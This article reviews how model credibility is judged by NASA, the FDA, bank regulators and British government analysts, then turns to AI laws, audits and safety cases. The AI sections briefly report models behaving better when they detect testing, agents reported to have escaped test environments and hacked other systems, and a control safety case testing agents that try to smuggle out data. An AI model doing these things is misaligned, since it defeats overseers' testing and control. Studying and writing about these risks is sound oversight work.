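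The levels can also be hard to interpret. As a guideline, NASA counts sensitivities as known for "few" inputs if the team has measured fewer than 20% of them. One team varied 60 of CovidSim's 940 parameters, about 6%, so the model would probably get a low score for robustness. Leaving the many irrelevant parameters out of the count could raise the score without any new evidence.

*Trustworthiness in Simulation*, a blog post by the simulation software vendor ESRD, describes charts of these scores as "ordinal assessments of process maturity". Ordinal scores only give an order. A model at level 4 has stronger evidence than one at level 2, but its errors are not necessarily half as large.

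### Models of medical devices

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, its standard for models of medical devices, in 2018. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on it in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). The guidance covers models based on physics or other first principles and excludes pure machine learning.

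In a webinar on the guidance, FDA (2024) staff described nine steps. The company first states the question it wants to answer, the model's role in answering it, and the risk of relying on the model. It then chooses what evidence to collect, decides how rigorous each piece must be, and explains why the plan would be sufficient. At this point it can ask the FDA for feedback. Finally, it carries out the plan, judges whether the results are good enough, and writes a report.

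As in NASA's scheme, the risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could cause. FDA staff stressed that the potential harm does not depend on the model. If a fractured implant could kill someone, the potential harm is high however good the simulation is.

V&V 40 relies much more on outputs than NASA's scale. *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists the standard's 13 credibility factors. Only one, software quality assurance, is mainly about how the developers work. The others include numerical error, the number of samples in the experiments, and how closely the model's outputs agree with the experimental results. Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021) state in *In silico trials* that there is "no validation in the absence of comparator data".

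If the ideal data are unavailable, companies can compare the model with something else. For example, it would be very difficult to measure how much a metal implant heats up inside a patient during an MRI scan, so a company can compare its model with an implant in a laboratory test. The FDA also accepts comparisons with animals, individual patients or whole populations, and says that good calibration results can sometimes support a model. The company must then explain why agreement in the test is relevant to the intended use. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of a hip implant model that engineers check on a synthetic bone, although its purpose is to predict what happens in patients with different anatomies.

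### An invented example

Suppose a company makes a stent, a metal mesh tube that holds an artery open, for use in the thigh. The stent comes in 12 sizes and must survive ten years, or about 400 million heartbeats. A machine that flexes a stent 50 times a second could test one size in about three months, but testing all 12 would be expensive. The company has a model that calculates the strain in the metal, meaning how far it stretches relative to its length.

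The question is whether any size will fracture within ten years. The company could use the model to find the size with the highest strain and then test that size on the machine. Or it could skip the fatigue test and rely on the model for all 12 sizes. A reasonable plan for each might be:

| | Model chooses the size to test | Model replaces the test |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the decision | Medium | High |
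| Harm from a wrong decision | High | High |
| Permitted numerical error | 5% | 1% |
| Stents measured in the laboratory | Five of one size | Ten each of four sizes |
| Bends applied to them | One typical bend | The full range seen in scans of patients' legs |
| Comparison with living tissue | None | Shape of the stent after implantation in animals |

Suppose the metal can tolerate a repeated strain of 0.40%, and the model predicts at most 0.38%. But the laboratory measurements show that the model's strains are consistently 8% too low. The true maximum is then about 0.41%, so the company can't use the model to show that the stents are safe. The company can still use the model to choose a size for testing, because an 8% error in every size doesn't change how the sizes rank by strain.

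Even the stricter plan includes no stents that have spent ten years in patients. The company has to argue that strain in the laboratory predicts fractures in a moving leg well. The FDA doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and its staff said the final judgement depends on justification, which is sometimes subjective.

At the webinar, somebody asked whether a company could get approval for a device in the highest risk class using models alone. Finn Donaldson, who leads an FDA review team, replied that this was possible in theory but would be quite challenging in practice. He thought combining simulations with real clinical data would be easier. This is probably the most useful general advice for high-risk models. When nobody can make a model credible enough, other evidence can make the decision depend on it less.

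The FDA has also drafted a similar scheme for drugs, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, which has seven steps and covers AI models.

### Bank models

Banks use models to decide whom to lend to, what their assets are worth and how much they might lose in a crisis. For 15 years, the main US guidance on these models was a letter called SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

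The guidance divides validation into an assessment of conceptual soundness, which covers the model's design, assumptions and data, and outcomes analysis, which compares outputs with what happened. Banks should also monitor the model while they use it.

Outcomes analysis works well for frequent events. If a model predicts that trading losses will exceed a certain amount on 1% of days, a bank should expect two or three such days in a year of 250 trading days. Ten would be strong evidence against the model. A bank can't test a model of losses in a once-in-a-generation recession this way, so it has to rely on conceptual soundness, tests on milder recessions and comparisons with other models. The Federal Reserve recommends outcomes analysis for models that rely heavily on expert judgement, but these often have the fewest outcomes to analyse.

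The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough authority to get it changed. If reviewers lack that authority, the bank may use the model despite the errors they find.

Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance covers documents, conduct and the model itself, but leaves most of the checking to the bank. It excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", though banks still have to decide for themselves how to control these systems.

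### The West Coast rail franchise

In August 2012, Britain's Department for Transport announced that it would award the West Coast rail franchise to FirstGroup instead of Virgin. It cancelled the competition less than two months later, after discovering serious mistakes in how it had assessed the bids.

The Laidlaw Inquiry found that many of them concerned the loan that each bidder's parent company had to promise in case the franchise ran short of money. The department had told bidders it would set the amount by running each bid through a model with 500 economic scenarios and increasing the loan until the bidder defaulted in no more than an acceptable share of them. The department's target was 4.4%, or 22 scenarios.

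Nobody could have checked this default rate against reality before awarding a franchise of more than 13 years. But careful reviewers could have found several of the mistakes without knowing the right answer:

- Officials had built the model to calibrate a different part of the contract, and knew that its assumptions might not withstand scrutiny from bidders.
- The model's outputs left out inflation. Officials didn't realise this, so the loan figures were too low by nearly 50%.
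- The model assumed that a 1% change in national income would change revenue by 1.4%, while the guidance for bidders used 1.8%.

A committee then departed from the published method and used its own judgement to settle on £190 million for FirstGroup and £40 million for Virgin. Officials nevertheless told the minister that the department had calculated the loan to keep the default rate at 4.4%. An accurate record of how the committee reached its figures might have prevented that misstatement, whereas even a perfect model would not have.

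The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) lists inadequate quality assurance among the causes. The Laidlaw Inquiry adds that internal and external reviews had identified significant risks, but they did not provide effective challenge because the department, under pressure, put finishing on time first.

### The Aqua Book

After this failure, the government commissioned *The Aqua Book*, a guide to checking the analysis behind its decisions, and published it in 2015. The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), requires someone independent of the analysts to check every piece of analysis, however small. The amount of checking should depend on the complexity of the work and the harm an error could do. A new method needs more checking and, as in the NASA and FDA schemes, an analysis needs less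 if it is only one part of a broad evidence base.

The guide also has analysts keep a log of assumptions, recording who made each one, why, and who approved it. Such a log would have been useful in the franchise competition, where the department's model and its guidance for bidders used different figures for the link between income and revenue. If the risk of error remains high after all practical checks, officials should consider abandoning the analysis, or at least make sure that whoever asked for it fully understands the risk. The same approach applies to AI and other models whose workings are hard to explain, although the Government Analysis Function acknowledges that achieving transparency and finding suitable experts will be harder.

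These procedures mostly cover documents and conduct, and they can miss errors. For example, the Department for Education's quality assurance missed an error in its school funding calculations for 2024–25. An independent review praised the team for taking responsibility for the error and learning from it.

Another department, which covers energy, trains reviewers on a model with planted errors. If departments recorded how many of these errors reviewers found, they would have some direct evidence of how well their reviews work.

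### What AI laws require

Developers of the most capable AI systems have a harder version of the same problem. They can test a model in many situations but can't observe every use in advance, and they can't let a catastrophe happen to find out whether the model would cause one. Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring developers to disclose their practices. A central requirement is that developers publish a safety framework explaining how they will assess and respond to severe risks.

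The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the laws in California and New York. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the Illinois audits, and The Next Web (August 2026) describes the European Commission's new powers.

| Law | Main requirements or powers | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Documents and some conduct |
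| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Documents and some conduct |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 | Mainly conduct |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The model, as well as documents and conduct |

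California can also fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. This gives developers some reason to keep their published promises, but also a reason to promise little, since a company that commits only to "appropriate testing" is much safer from fines than one that commits to a specific test and could be caught skipping it. Whistleblower protection helps because employees may know that a company's conduct doesn't match its documents.

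Incident reports are a kind of output evidence, since they describe what a system did in the world. But they arrive after the event, and a developer can report only the incidents it notices, so a short reporting deadline makes little difference if nobody notices the incident for two months.

The EU's power to evaluate models comes closest to output testing. An evaluation can reveal that a model is clearly more dangerous than its developer's documents indicate. But official evaluators face the same difficulties as other testers. For example, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. The Commission may soon use its other powers too. Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that it planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, after both had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next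 Web (October 2026), some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing.

### Graded audits and safety cases

An audit could involve anything from reading a company's policies to inspecting its computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish audits by thoroughness. The lowest is an audit of limited duration, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Unlike a simple pass, the level would show the public how thorough the audit was. It would not measure the system's safety, since a very thorough audit could find serious problems.

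When auditors have deep access, the public version of their assessment may leave out much of the most informative evidence, as with METR's assessment of Anthropic. Outside readers then have to trust the auditor's judgement, so they also need to evaluate the auditor's process.

Others propose assurance cases for AI, usually called safety cases. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), Korbak and colleagues outline one for a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company. The main claim is that the agent won't smuggle out sensitive information. To test this in an imitation of the company's systems, a team builds models that try to do so, and the developers measure how often their safeguards stop them.

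The argument also depends on three other claims: the team made its models about as good at stealing information as the real agent could be, the safeguards work at least as well in the real company as in the imitation, and the developers are cautious when they use the test results to estimate the real risk. Tests support the main claim, but an evaluator has to judge these three partly from how the developers designed and ran the experiment. The case doesn't assume that the agent is trustworthy, which is one of the hardest things to test.

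### Paperwork and predictions of failure

The most common criticism of these schemes is that people learn to produce the documents without doing the thinking. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft before one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated writing the case as a formality.

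Defenders of documentation can cite the same review. The safety case had left many hazards open or unclassified, so a careful reader could have seen that the work was incomplete. The written record also let investigators establish who had approved what. Similarly, the Laidlaw Inquiry could compare the department's published method with the one it used. Showing that officials had treated bidders unfairly would have been much harder without the published method.

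These cases support requiring documents with specific claims and giving someone the time and authority to challenge those claims. The cases don't show that a higher score means a lower chance of failure. NASA is in a good position to test this, because many of its models describe vehicles that later fly. It could compare each model's scores at release with the errors engineers found after the flight.

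When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors about its safety and soundness, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review. It had also changed an assumption in its model of interest-rate risk, with little justification, which made the risk look smaller. The number of warnings suggested trouble, but neither the bank nor its supervisors acted on it in time. However, investigators chose this bank because it had failed. To know how well warnings predict failure, we would also need to know how many banks with about 30 warnings survived.
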